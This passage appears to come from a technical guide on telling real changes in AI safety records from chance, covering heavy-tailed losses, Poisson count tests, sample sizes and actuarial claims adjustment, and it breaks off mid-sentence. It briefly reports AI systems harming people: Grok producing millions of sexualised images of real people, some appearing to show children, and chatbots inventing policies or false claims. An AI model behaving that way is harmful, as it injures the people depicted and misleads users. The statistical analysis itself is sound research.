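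The plot also fails when the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. Ghosh and Resnick (2009) proved in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* that the plot then approaches a random curve instead of a fixed line. Data from two different years can therefore produce very different slopes even if the underlying process hasn't changed. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) offers an alternative that doesn't require a finite mean.

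Lognormal data are also a problem here because their mean excess rises along a curve that bends slowly. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* estimates that it takes more than 10,000 observations to tell this curve from a straight line.

Cooke and Nieboer add a test for large data sets. They sort the losses randomly into groups of 10 or 50, add up each group and plot the mean excess of the sums. If the variance is finite, adding losses evens them out and the slope of the plot drops sharply. The slope dropped sharply for US hospital bills and changed markedly for crop insurance. It barely changed for flood insurance claims per dollar of local income, which suggests that flood claims have infinite variance. The flood and crop plots used roughly the 5,000 largest entries.

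### The Hill estimate of α

The Hill estimate uses only the k largest incidents. With severities ordered from largest, X₁, to smallest, the analyst divides each of the top k by the next one down, X₍k+1₎, takes logarithms, averages them and inverts the result:

α̂ = 1 ÷ [(1/k) × Σ log(Xᵢ / X₍k+1₎)], summed over i = 1 to k

The method works because the logarithm of a power-law variable follows an exponential distribution with rate α. The four largest incidents in the service's first year give an estimate of 0.7 for α, which implies an infinite mean. Repeating the calculation without the $910,000 incident gives 2.7, which implies that both the mean and the variance are finite. The conclusion therefore depends on one incident out of 20. Every estimate of α should come with a leave-one-out check like this one.

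The estimate also depends on k. Cooke and Nieboer suggest keeping k below about a tenth of the record. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a flat stretch, but there may not be one. For the lognormal distribution above, a very large sample would give an α of about 1.7 from the values above 2, about 2.4 from the top 5 percent and about 3 from the top 1 percent. The estimate of 1.7 wrongly implies infinite variance. A steady climb as k shrinks suggests that the data don't follow a power law. With 500 observations, though, the top 1 percent is only five values, so the climb is hard to distinguish from noise.

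Even if the power law is exact, the standard error of an estimate of α from k tail incidents is about α/√k. *The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016) cites a rule of thumb from Clauset and colleagues that a reliable estimate takes at least 50 observations. But with k = 50 and an estimate of 1.2, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.9 to 1.5, so the analyst can't tell whether the mean is finite. Ruling out α = 1 at the same estimate would take about 140 tail incidents. If these are a tenth of the record, the record needs about 1,400 incidents with known severities.

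### Measured tails in other fields

Published values of α need careful reading because authors use different conventions. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a study of cybercrime complaints, reports a "tail index" of 0.81 to 0.85. The paper uses that term for ξ, which is 1/α, so α is about 1.2. Mistaking the reported figure for α would wrongly imply an infinite mean. Other authors report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.

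The table below converts every figure to α. Besides the cybercrime complaints, it includes the number of personal records lost in each data breach, from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), and financial losses from cyber events, from *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021). The nuclear figure comes from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017).

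| Losses | Source | α | Mean severity, if there is no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial losses from cyber events, 2008–2020 | *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* | below 0.5 for the typical firm | infinite |
| Costs of nuclear accidents since Three Mile Island | Wheatley and colleagues | 0.5–0.6 | infinite |
| Personal records lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.6–0.8 | infinite |
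| Large marine liability claims | Albrecher and Beirlant | 0.9–1.25 | uncertain |
| Cybercrime complaints | *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | about 1.2 | finite |
| US hospital bills | Cooke and Nieboer | about 3 | finite |

Different measures of safety can diverge widely, as they did for nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents per reactor became rarer and that the median cost fell to less than a third after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the costs developed an extremely heavy tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data combined.

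The figures for data breaches are less settled than the table suggests. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a lognormal distribution described breach sizes, and that neither size nor frequency had grown over a decade. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined hacks since 2014 and found that a lognormal distribution and a power law with a ceiling fitted equally well. It also found that the number of very large breaches was growing faster than the number of moderate ones. The studies cover different years and kinds of breach, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that researchers can disagree about the shape of the tail even with years of numerical data.

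Maillart and Sornette point out that when α is below 1, total losses grow faster than time, in proportion to t^(1/α). At α = 0.7, three years of losses are typically 4.8 times one year's, so the yearly average over three years is 1.6 times the loss in a typical single year. Anyone who compares the latest year with a three-year average will therefore usually see an improvement even when nothing has changed. The analyst should compare periods of equal length and, if use has grown, also compare equal amounts of exposure.

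### What is known about AI

Nobody appears to have published a tail distribution fitted to AI losses. The closest work is a study of how AI harms spread across severity grades, but that is a different question.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses MIT's grades for 1,498 incidents. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally people share income, to several measures at once. MIT grades each incident from 1 to 5 on three measures (direct, indirect and inferred harm) for each of ten types of harm. For each type, the paper counts how many incidents had each grade on these measures, then calculates Gini indices, which are higher when the incidents are concentrated in fewer grades.

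Environmental harm has the highest concentration index of any harm type, 0.461, because nearly all incidents are in the bottom grade, not because a few disasters cause most of the damage. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has a grade above negligible for direct environmental damage. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident had grade 1 on all three measures, and the same value if every incident had grade 5.

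Giudici and colleagues caution that a higher index does not mean greater severity. They also calculate a score that accounts for the order of the grades. For direct harm, this score ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, almost the reverse of the index's ranking.

A more basic obstacle is that the grades rank incidents without measuring how much worse one grade is than another. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have grade 1 and 10 have grade 5. If a grade-5 incident costs 100 times as much as a grade-1 incident, the ten account for 46 percent of the two groups' combined losses. If it costs 10,000 times as much, they account for 99 percent. Since there is no higher grade, a loss of $1 billion and one of $100 billion could both be graded 5. All five checks need actual amounts, so none of them works on these grades. MIT's data also has fields for the number of people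 involved, which would be a better starting point for a tail estimate if enough of them are filled in.

### Are the largest AI losses growing?

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI risk shows "signs of thickening tails". They believe incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use but the worst ones are getting more expensive. The well-known case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which the company said had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI developers, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions.

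The report also gives reasons to expect this trend. Businesses are using AI for more consequential work, and its capabilities are improving faster than its reliability. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once. The report concludes that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls these risks. Selling more policies would then no longer protect an insurer, because each new policy would add more exposure to catastrophe than its premium could cover.

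The argument about shared suppliers is convincing, but the sequence of cases is much weaker evidence. The cases were chosen as illustrations. The Air Canada refund was a famous loss in 2022 but far from the largest, since people had already died in crashes involving automated vehicles in 2016 and 2018. The refund case also ended in an award, whereas the later amounts are mostly what plaintiffs claim or might receive.

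The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if severity hasn't changed, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. In a power law with tail exponent α, the typical maximum among n incidents grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If incidents double every year for three years, the typical maximum becomes 8 times larger at α = 1 and nearly 20 times larger at α = 0.7. A record loss is evidence of a thicker tail only if it exceeds what the increase in incidents would produce.

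### Grok's images and Anthropic's settlement

Two recent cases are large enough to largely determine almost any total that includes them. In one, around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days, counting only images of women.

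If everything that follows from one fault counts as one incident, the Grok episode is a single entry with a severity in the millions. In a record of 1,498 incidents, as many as in the MIT data, Grok would account for 67 percent of all such images on the higher estimate and 55 percent on the lower one, even if every other incident had produced 1,000 of them. Whether the record includes the episode therefore matters more than which estimate is used.

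The 11 days of the Grok incident ran from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. Dating the incident by when the harm began puts all of it in 2025, although eight of the days were in 2026. This choice could reverse a comparison of the two years by number of images, so the comparison should either split the images by date or show the result with and without Grok.

The other case is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, which received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). If the same period also had twenty losses of $50 million each, the settlement would make up 60 percent of the total.

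This loss probably doesn't belong in a record of harm from AI use, though. The claims concerned how the company had obtained the books, and the harm would have been the same if nobody had ever used the resulting model, so dividing the loss by conversations or users would make no sense. Trout and colleagues likewise mention the copyright cases only in a footnote, as disputes about training. Someone comparing the safety of two models in use should leave the settlement out, although an insurer covering everything a developer might be liable for should include it.

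## Calculating how large a difference chance can produce

Before attributing a difference between two periods to a change in safety, an analyst should calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. This is simple to calculate for incident counts. For total harm, the answer depends on how heavy the tail of the harm distribution is, and when the tail exponent α is below 1, even a tenfold change can easily be due to chance.

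### Comparing two counts

The standard test assumes that incidents arrive independently at a constant rate per unit of exposure, so that each period's count follows a Poisson distribution. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, use it to compare failure rates in Microsoft's cloud. They derive it in three steps:

1. If both periods have the same rate λ and their exposures are t₁ and t₂, the expected counts are λt₁ and λt₂.
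2. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, with mean λ(t₁ + t₂).
3. Dividing the probability of a particular pair of counts by the probability of their sum n makes λ cancel out.

What remains is a binomial distribution:

P(j of the n incidents fall in the second period) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), with p = t₂/(t₁ + t₂)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j incidents out of n. With equal exposure, p is one half, so the test is equivalent to tossing a fair coin once for each incident. Suppose incidents fall from 20 to 10. In 30 coin tosses, a split at least this uneven in either direction occurs 9.9 percent of the time. This fall of half is not significant by the usual 5 percent standard, although a fall from 21 to 9 would be.

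Differences in exposure can change the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 12 for 2025. If exposure had been equal, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 1.3 percent of the time. But they estimate that relevant conversations tripled, so if the rate had not changed, each entry would have had a three-quarters chance of falling in 2025. That year would then have 12 or more of the 14 entries in 28 percent of cases. The test treats exposure as exact, so any error in an estimated exposure, such as driverless-car mileage, adds uncertainty that the test does not include.

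The fall in airline accidents from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025 could also easily be due to chance. Given the number of flights, chance alone would produce a gap in the accident rate at least this large in about three quarters of such pairs of years. Fatal accidents rose from one in 2023 to eight in 2025. If traffic were equal in both years, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 3.9 percent of the time. That figure assumes that nobody chose the two years by looking at their counts, and it is too low if an analyst picked 2023 as the base because it was unusually good.

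### How many incidents a comparison needs

A result that isn't significant may only mean that there were too few incidents. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent.

The required counts follow from a convenient property of the Poisson distribution. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever its mean, unless the mean is very small. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

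√μ₁ − √μ₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.71 ≈ 1.98

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected counts. As a rule of thumb, their square roots must differ by about 2. With equal exposure, this gives the following requirements:

| Real fall in frequency | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 30% | 147 | 103 |
| 20% | about 350 | about 280 |
| 10% | about 1,490 | about 1,340 |

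Other approximations give similar numbers. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) gives formulas that produce 47 against 24 for a halving if the analyst compares the counts directly, and 49 against 25 if the comparison is on a logarithmic scale.

The made-up service from earlier, with 20 incidents a year, is far from these numbers. Its developer would have to cut incidents by about 70 percent, to six a year, to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result after one year. Smaller improvements could be real and valuable, but comparing two years of counts would usually not reveal them.

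### When incidents come in clusters

Pandey and colleagues warn that the Poisson process is "almost never a good model for real-world data". Counts usually vary more than the model allows, which is called overdispersion. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, examined the daily number of data breaches in the United States and ruled out a Poisson distribution because it fitted so badly. A negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variation, fitted well. They suggest that the extra variation may arise because organisations suffer breaches at different rates, or because companies announce breaches together, for example before holidays.

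If the variance is φ times the mean, the required counts grow by a factor of φ. Detecting a halving takes 92 incidents in the first period and 46 in the second when φ = 2, and 230 and 115 when φ = 5. Ignoring the extra variation also produces more false alarms. At φ = 2.3, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent gives false alarms about 20 percent of the time.

That value comes from a trial described in *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma*. The trial's designers had assumed that asthma attacks would follow a Poisson distribution and planned for 222 patients, but the later analysis found an overdispersion factor of 2.3. Even a factor of 2 would have required more than 444 patients.

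Overdispersion can occur when a single fault produces several incidents. Pandey and colleagues model this with a compound Poisson process, in which each arrival brings a random number of events. If every fault in an AI system produced exactly five incidents, φ would be 5. The 230 incidents would then come from 46 faults, and counting the incidents separately would add no information beyond the number of faults.

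Pandey and colleagues also prove that replacing the test's binomial distribution with a more realistic one only moves the threshold and doesn't improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. An analyst can therefore keep the simple test and set a stricter threshold, for example by checking how often the test gives false alarms on pairs of periods with no known change.

The rate itself can also vary for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change in who uses the product, and larger counts do not reduce this variation. Cundill and Alexander give the example of a hookworm vaccine trial that measures parasite eggs in stool samples. The average count is 71.4 without the vaccine and 50 with it. By their formula, the trial would need only three people in each group if the counts were Poisson. It needs 505 in each group because some people carry far more worms than others.

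When each side of a comparison is a single year, variation in the underlying rate from year to year raises the number of incidents needed to detect a change. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 percent, the same formula gives 73 incidents against 36 to detect a halving, instead of the 49 against 25 needed when the rate is constant. At 15 percent, it gives 185 against 93. Above about 17.5 percent, no number of incidents gives 80 percent power to detect a halving. For a fall of a fifth, the limit on yearly variation is less than 6 percent.

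The remedy is to compare more years. Solomon, Robele and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, used a formula by Hayes and Bennett to choose the number of neighbourhoods in their trial. With years in place of neighbourhoods, it becomes

years on each side = 1 + 7.85 × [(r₁ + r₂)/y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, y is the exposure per year, k is the standard deviation of the underlying rate divided by its mean, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. Solomon and colleagues cite a guideline that k is often at most 0.25 for health outcomes and seldom above 0.5. If each year had so many incidents that the Poisson part no longer mattered, detecting a halving would still take 4 years on each side at k = 0.25 and 11 at k = 0.5. Few AI products stay on the market that long in one form.

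Developers can avoid much of this by running the old and new versions at the same time on randomly assigned users, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Microsoft does something similar when it compares machines that received an update with a control group that didn't.

The AIID's count rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution with a constant rate, the probability of a rise this large would be about one in ten million. The rise would stay statistically significant unless the variance was more than seven times the mean, which is possible for counts based on news. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months but had 435 in January 2026, six Poisson standard deviations above that average. If January was one of the six months, the variance of the monthly counts was at least 8.7 times their mean, although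 some of that may reflect growth in incidents.

### Periods with no incidents

A period with no incidents doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the rate is λ and the exposure is t, the probability of no incidents is e^(−λt), which equals 5 percent when λt is about 3. The upper limit of the 95 percent range is therefore

λ ≤ 3/t

Under the rule of three, if n conversations produce no incidents, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. Two million conversations without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 incidents per million. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

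Suppose, as before, that the made-up service has a very large incident about once every two years. A single year without one rules out only rates above three a year, which is six times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of one every two years takes six such years. Researchers who study wars have the same difficulty interpreting long periods of peace.

The rule bounds the rate in one period, but it doesn't show that the rate fell. If both periods have equal exposure, a fall from five incidents to none has a probability of 6.3 percent in the two-sided coin test. A fall from six to none has a probability of 3.1 percent and is the smallest fall to zero that counts as significant.

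The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before interpreting a result of zero. If a database records only one incident in ten, the limit on the true rate is 30/t.

Drug regulators are similarly careful about side effects that appear only in voluntary reports after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise companies not to calculate frequencies from these reports. They tell companies to apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied instead, even though this can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. AI incident databases resemble voluntary reporting systems, so a year without entries is weak evidence that no incidents occurred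 unless the developer also searched its own records.

### Totals when the variance is finite

Counts ignore severity, so an analyst who wants to know whether the expected loss fell has to compare totals, which vary more. How much more follows from the variance formula for independent incidents, part of a standard insurance model that the paper *Dark Speculation* (2025) also applies to catastrophic AI risk. With N expected incidents and a mean severity of m, the expected total is Nm and its variance is Nm²(1 + CV²). The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of severity divided by its mean. Dividing the variance by the square of the expected total gives

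relative variance of the total = (1 + CV²)/N

The relative variance of a count is 1/N. If frequency falls and severity stays the same, comparing totals therefore requires 1 + CV² times as many incidents as comparing counts. Actuaries use the same factor in their credibility standard, which sets how many claims a record must contain before they rely on it fully.

| Measure | Multiplier | To detect a halving | To detect a fall of a fifth |
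|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 46 against 23 | 350 against 280 |
| Total, CV = 1 | 2 | 92 against 46 | 700 against 560 |
| Total, CV = 3 | 10 | 460 against 230 | 3,500 against 2,800 |
| Total, CV = 7 | 50 | 2,300 against 1,150 | 17,500 against 14,000 |

An exponential distribution has a CV of 1. A lognormal distribution's mean is √(1 + CV²) times its median, so the mean is about 3 times the median at a CV of 3 and about 7 times the median at a CV of 7. Neither CV would be surprising for AI losses. At a CV of 7, detecting a halving takes about twice as many incidents as the AIID has ever collected.

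The CV calculated from a short record is often far below the true value. With n incidents, the calculated value of 1 + CV² cannot exceed n, and it reaches n only if one incident causes the entire loss. A record of 20 incidents therefore cannot give a CV above 4.4, even if the true value is 7 or infinite.

A related calculation shows how much information a record contains:

effective number of incidents = (sum of severities)² ÷ sum of squared severities

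The effective number of incidents is n divided by 1 + CV². The service's first year had 20 incidents but an effective number of only 1.2, because one of them caused 91 percent of the loss. The second year's effective number is 13.4 because that year had no very large incident. This does not make the second total much more precise, since very large incidents are the main source of uncertainty and that year's record doesn't include any. An analyst comparing two periods should calculate the CV from both together, and preferably from a longer record.

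### Totals when α is below 1

When the tail index α is below 1, the mean and variance are infinite, so the factor 1 + CV² is undefined. We can still calculate exactly how large a difference chance can produce between two long periods with the same number of incidents and the same severity distribution.

Adding up many losses with a finite variance gives a total that approximately follows a bell curve. With α below 1, the total instead approaches a positive stable distribution, whose tail is as heavy as that of a single loss. The comparison then depends on the ratio of two independent variables with this distribution. Lamperti found a simple formula for that ratio's density in 1958, although the stable distribution itself has no simple density for most values of α. James (2010), in *Lamperti-type laws*, gives the density of the ratio raised to the power α:

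f(y) = sin(πα) ÷ [πα × (y² + 2y cos(πα) + 1)]

Sibisi and Sibisi (2026), in *Representation-free Densities of Ratios and Powers of Stable Variables*, derive the same density by a different route. Adding up its area from 0 to r^α gives the probability that the second total is at most r times the first:

P(second total ÷ first total ≤ r) = arg(1 + r^α e^(iπα)) ÷ (πα)

The "arg" of a complex number is its angle, so you can work out the formula with a drawing. The first arrow starts at the origin and points right, with length 1. The second starts at the tip of the first and has length r^α, turned 180α degrees anticlockwise from the first arrow's direction. The probability is the angle between the first arrow and the line from the origin to the second arrow's tip, divided by 180α degrees.

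For α = 0.7 and r = 1/2, the arrow is 0.616 long and turned by 126 degrees. Its tip is 0.638 to the right of the origin and 0.498 above it, at an angle of 38 degrees, so the probability is 38/126, or 30 percent. At r = 1 the angle is half of 180α degrees for any α, so the second total is equally likely to be higher or lower, as it should be. At α = 0.5 the formula simplifies to (2/π) × arctan(√r).

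| α | Total at least halves | Total falls by 90% or more | Range of ratios in 95% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 2% | 1/6.4 to 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 8% | 1/49 to 49 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 20% | 1/648 to 648 |

Increases are just as likely as falls. At α = 0.7, the total therefore at least halves or at least doubles in 60 percent of comparisons, even when safety has not changed. A fall would have to reach 98 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the service's 90 percent fall would not be significant, even before accounting for the small number of incidents.

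Maillart and Sornette estimated α at 0.6 to 0.8 for the number of records lost in data breaches. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2014 Symantec report that found a fivefold rise in exposed identities in one year. At α = 0.7, chance produces a rise of at least that size in 14 percent of comparisons. Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution instead and also found that chance could explain the apparent growth.

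Comparing longer periods does not reduce the effect of chance. The ratio of two counts varies less as the counts grow, but r in this formula has the same distribution for 1,000 incidents as for a million, because the largest incident grows as fast as the total. Real improvements are therefore very hard to detect. If the frequency of incidents halves and α is 0.7, the typical total falls by 63 percent, but the second total is still higher than the first in 24 percent of comparisons. A test at the 5 percent level detects this change only about 6 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected if nothing had changed.

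A ceiling on losses eventually makes the totals stable, but only once there are enough incidents for losses near the ceiling to be common. Suppose α is 0.7, the smallest loss is $1,000 and no loss can exceed $1 billion. The largest loss among n incidents is typically about $1,000 × n^(1/0.7), which reaches the ceiling at roughly 16,000 incidents. With far fewer incidents, the formula is a better guide than the finite variance.

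### When α is between 1 and 2

For α between 1 and 2, the ratio of the two totals does approach 1 as the periods get longer, though slowly, and no equally simple formula covers realistic numbers of incidents. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, found that sums of such losses were still noticeably different from their limiting distribution after 1,000 terms. Simulating the comparison is safer:

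1. Choose a value of α, a smallest loss L and, if there is one, a ceiling.
2. Draw a number of incidents for each period from a Poisson distribution, or from a negative binomial if incidents cluster. Use the same rate per unit of exposure for both periods.
3. For each incident, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and set the loss to L × U^(−1/α). Replace any loss above the ceiling with the ceiling.
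4. Add up the losses in each period and divide the second total by the first.
5. Repeat this at least 10,000 times and count how often the ratio is as far from 1 as the observed one, in either direction. Count a halving and a doubling as equally far.
6. Run everything again with other plausible values of α.

The last step matters because a short record can't determine α precisely. If the power law fits only the larger losses, the simulation can draw the smaller ones from the actual record. Drawing every loss from the record, as a standard bootstrap does, would underestimate the differences chance can produce, since no simulated loss could exceed the largest one so far.

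Taleb offers a measure of how much data a heavy-tailed mean needs. Let M(n) be the average distance between the sum of n losses and its expected value. The measure, κ (kappa), is defined by

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

For a bell curve, κ is 0 and M(n) grows in proportion to the square root of n. As κ approaches 1, M(n) grows almost as fast as n, so extra data hardly make the average more reliable. Taleb publishes values of κ for sums of up to 100 losses. The other columns below are calculated from those values and from how very large samples behave.

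| α | κ for 100 losses | Average error of the mean of 100 losses | Losses needed to match 30 from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 4% | about 60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 10% | about 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 22% | about 500 |
| 1.25 | 0.77 | 45% | about 9,000 |

"Match" here means that averaging reduces the typical error, relative to that of a single loss, by the same proportion. Taleb's own sample sizes are much larger, at 543 losses for α = 3 and more than a billion for the 80/20 rule (α of about 1.14). They come from a shortcut that raises the bell-curve sample size to the power 1/(1 − κ), but the paper's definition of κ implies the smaller power (2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ). The variance is finite at α = 3, so the central limit theorem provides a separate check, which gives a requirement of at most 73 losses. For the 80/20 rule, the corrected number exceeds a million, so the practical conclusion still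 holds.

Taleb also treats any κ above 0.15 as a warning that the normal approximation is unreliable. A power law with α = 4 has a finite variance, but its κ is still 0.21 after 100 losses. The incident numbers based on 1 + CV² rely on that approximation, so they are worth checking by simulation too when losses are skewed.

### Sampling error and reporting bias

Suppose two periods each have about 1,000 independent incidents and nothing changes between them. How much their figures can differ by chance depends almost entirely on what the analyst measures.

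| Measure | Second period ÷ first, in 95% of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Count | 0.92 to 1.09 |
| Total, CV = 1 | 0.88 to 1.13 |
| Total, CV = 3 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| Total, CV = 7 | about 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Total, α = 0.7 | 1/49 to 49 |

A large count therefore has little sampling error, but it can still be badly wrong because of how incidents reach the record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The shares that pass each filter multiply, so if 80 percent of incidents pass each one, the database includes 26 percent of them. If the share rises to 85 percent at each filter, it includes 38 percent, and the count goes up by 44 percent with no change in harm. Ten times as many incidents would narrow the range for chance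 to about 3 percent either way, but would not reduce the 44 percent increase.

Biases that stay constant cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. That bias makes it hard to compare a large company with a small one, but it matters less when comparing a company's record with its own record a year later.

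Some biases change over time. Trout and colleagues point out that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect, without having measured it, that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the AIID's count understates the growth in incidents. Abraham and colleagues include Google search trends in their model to help separate surges of attention from changes in risk.

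Loss totals have both kinds of error. They vary with the few largest incidents, and they depend on whether the database includes those incidents and whether anyone has published what they cost. *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether companies' financial filings had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident. When a filing had not, the incident might have cost the company nothing, or the company might not have disclosed the cost. If the made-up service had settled its $910,000 incident confidentially and the incident had never been recorded, the first year's count would fall only from 20 to 19, but its total loss would fall from $1 million to $90,000.

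## Adjusting for large and late losses as actuaries do

Insurers have to set next year's premiums long before they have the thousands of claims needed to compare totals reliably. Actuaries therefore first adjust the record by estimating what recent claims will eventually cost, allowing for changes in use and prices, and counting each very large loss only up to a limit.

In the made-up example below, an insurer covers one AI service for five years and reviews its losses at the end of the fifth. It counts all claims from one incident as one loss. An incident in Year 4 cost $20 million, which the insurer has already paid, and no other incident cost more than $1 million. Losses reported so far are $23.4 million for Year 4 and $2.4 million for Year 5, a fall of 90 percent.

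### Estimating what recent years will finally cost

Much of this fall comes from timing. Someone harmed in Year 5 may not sue until Year 6, and the case may not settle until Year 8. Albrecher and Beirlant distinguish unreported losses from reported losses that the insurer has not yet settled. The amount paid so far on an unsettled loss is only a lower bound on its final cost, and liability insurance claims can take decades to settle.

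Actuaries estimate the missing part with a claims triangle, which shows how the reported cost of each year's incidents grew over time. This one is in millions of dollars and leaves out the $20 million incident, because its cost is already final.

| Year of incident | After 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months | 60 months | Estimated final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
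| Year 2 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.64 | | 2.90 |
| Year 3 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 3.20 | | | 4.22 |
| Year 4 | 1.70 | 3.40 | | | | 6.73 |
| Year 5 | 2.40 | | | | | 9.50 |

The usual method, called the chain ladder, fills in the last column as follows:

1. Take the four years that have reached 24 months. Their losses add up to 4.00 after 12 months and 8.00 after 24, so losses grow by a factor of 2.0 in that time.
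2. Do the same for each later pair of columns. The factors are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1.
3. Multiply each year's latest figure by all the factors it has still to go through. For Year 5, this gives 2.40 × 2.0 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 9.50.

The method assumes that Year 5 will develop as earlier years did and, in this example, that losses don't change after 60 months. Reported ordinary losses fell from $3.4 million to $2.4 million, but their estimated final cost rose from $6.7 million to $9.5 million. With the $20 million incident included, total loss fell by 90 percent using the reported figures and by 64 percent using the estimated final costs.

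The triangle can't show whether Year 5 will have a very large loss of its own. According to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2021), a professional body for actuaries, the part of losses above a high threshold takes significantly longer to develop than the part below it. A lawsuit that the insurer now values at $50,000 could still end in a verdict of many millions. Seeing no large loss after 12 months is therefore weaker evidence that a year will have none than seeing no large loss after 60 months.

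Incident counts also seem to grow as late reports are added. In November 2026, an announcement by the insurer Allianz, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), cited MIT figures of 307 incidents for 2024 and 453 for 2025. Stanford HAI's survey had 233 and 362. Both sets come from the AIID, so late additions probably explain much of the difference, although MIT may also select or date entries differently. In the newer figures, incidents rose 48 percent from 2024 to 2025, instead of 55 percent.

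### Adjusting for use and inflation

The service in the example had 10, 16, 24, 40 and 60 million uses in Years 1 to 5. Ordinary losses rose 41 percent between Years 4 and 5, but ordinary losses per million uses fell 6 percent, from $168,000 to $158,000.

Older losses also have to be restated in current prices. If the cost of settling a given claim rises by 5 percent a year, Year 4's ordinary losses come to $177,000 per million uses in Year 5 prices, and the fall becomes 10 percent. Consumer prices are a poor guide to how fast settlement costs rise. The Casualty Actuarial Society's slides describe "social inflation", in which lawsuits become more expensive because, for example, outside investors fund them or juries award larger punitive damages.

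The inflation rate should come from comparable claims that don't involve AI. If an analyst measured it from the AI claims, and AI incidents were becoming more harmful, the adjustment would remove the increase the comparison was meant to detect.

The remaining 10 percent fall depends heavily on the first development factor. The later factors apply to both years, so an error in them cancels out of the comparison. But the first factor, for growth from 12 to 24 months, applies only to Year 5. If that year's losses grow by a factor of 2.23 instead of 2.0, the improvement disappears. The factor has ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 so far, but four observations are little evidence of how much a change in the courts or in the claims department could move it.

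### Capping each loss and charging for the excess

The $20 million incident, or $21 million in Year 5 prices, still dominates the comparison. Actuaries deal with this by capping losses, counting each one only up to a fixed limit. With a cap of $1 million, the incident adds $25,000 per million uses to Year 4's loss rate instead of $525,000.

Capping alone would leave out real losses that somebody has to pay for, so the actuary adds back a long-run average:

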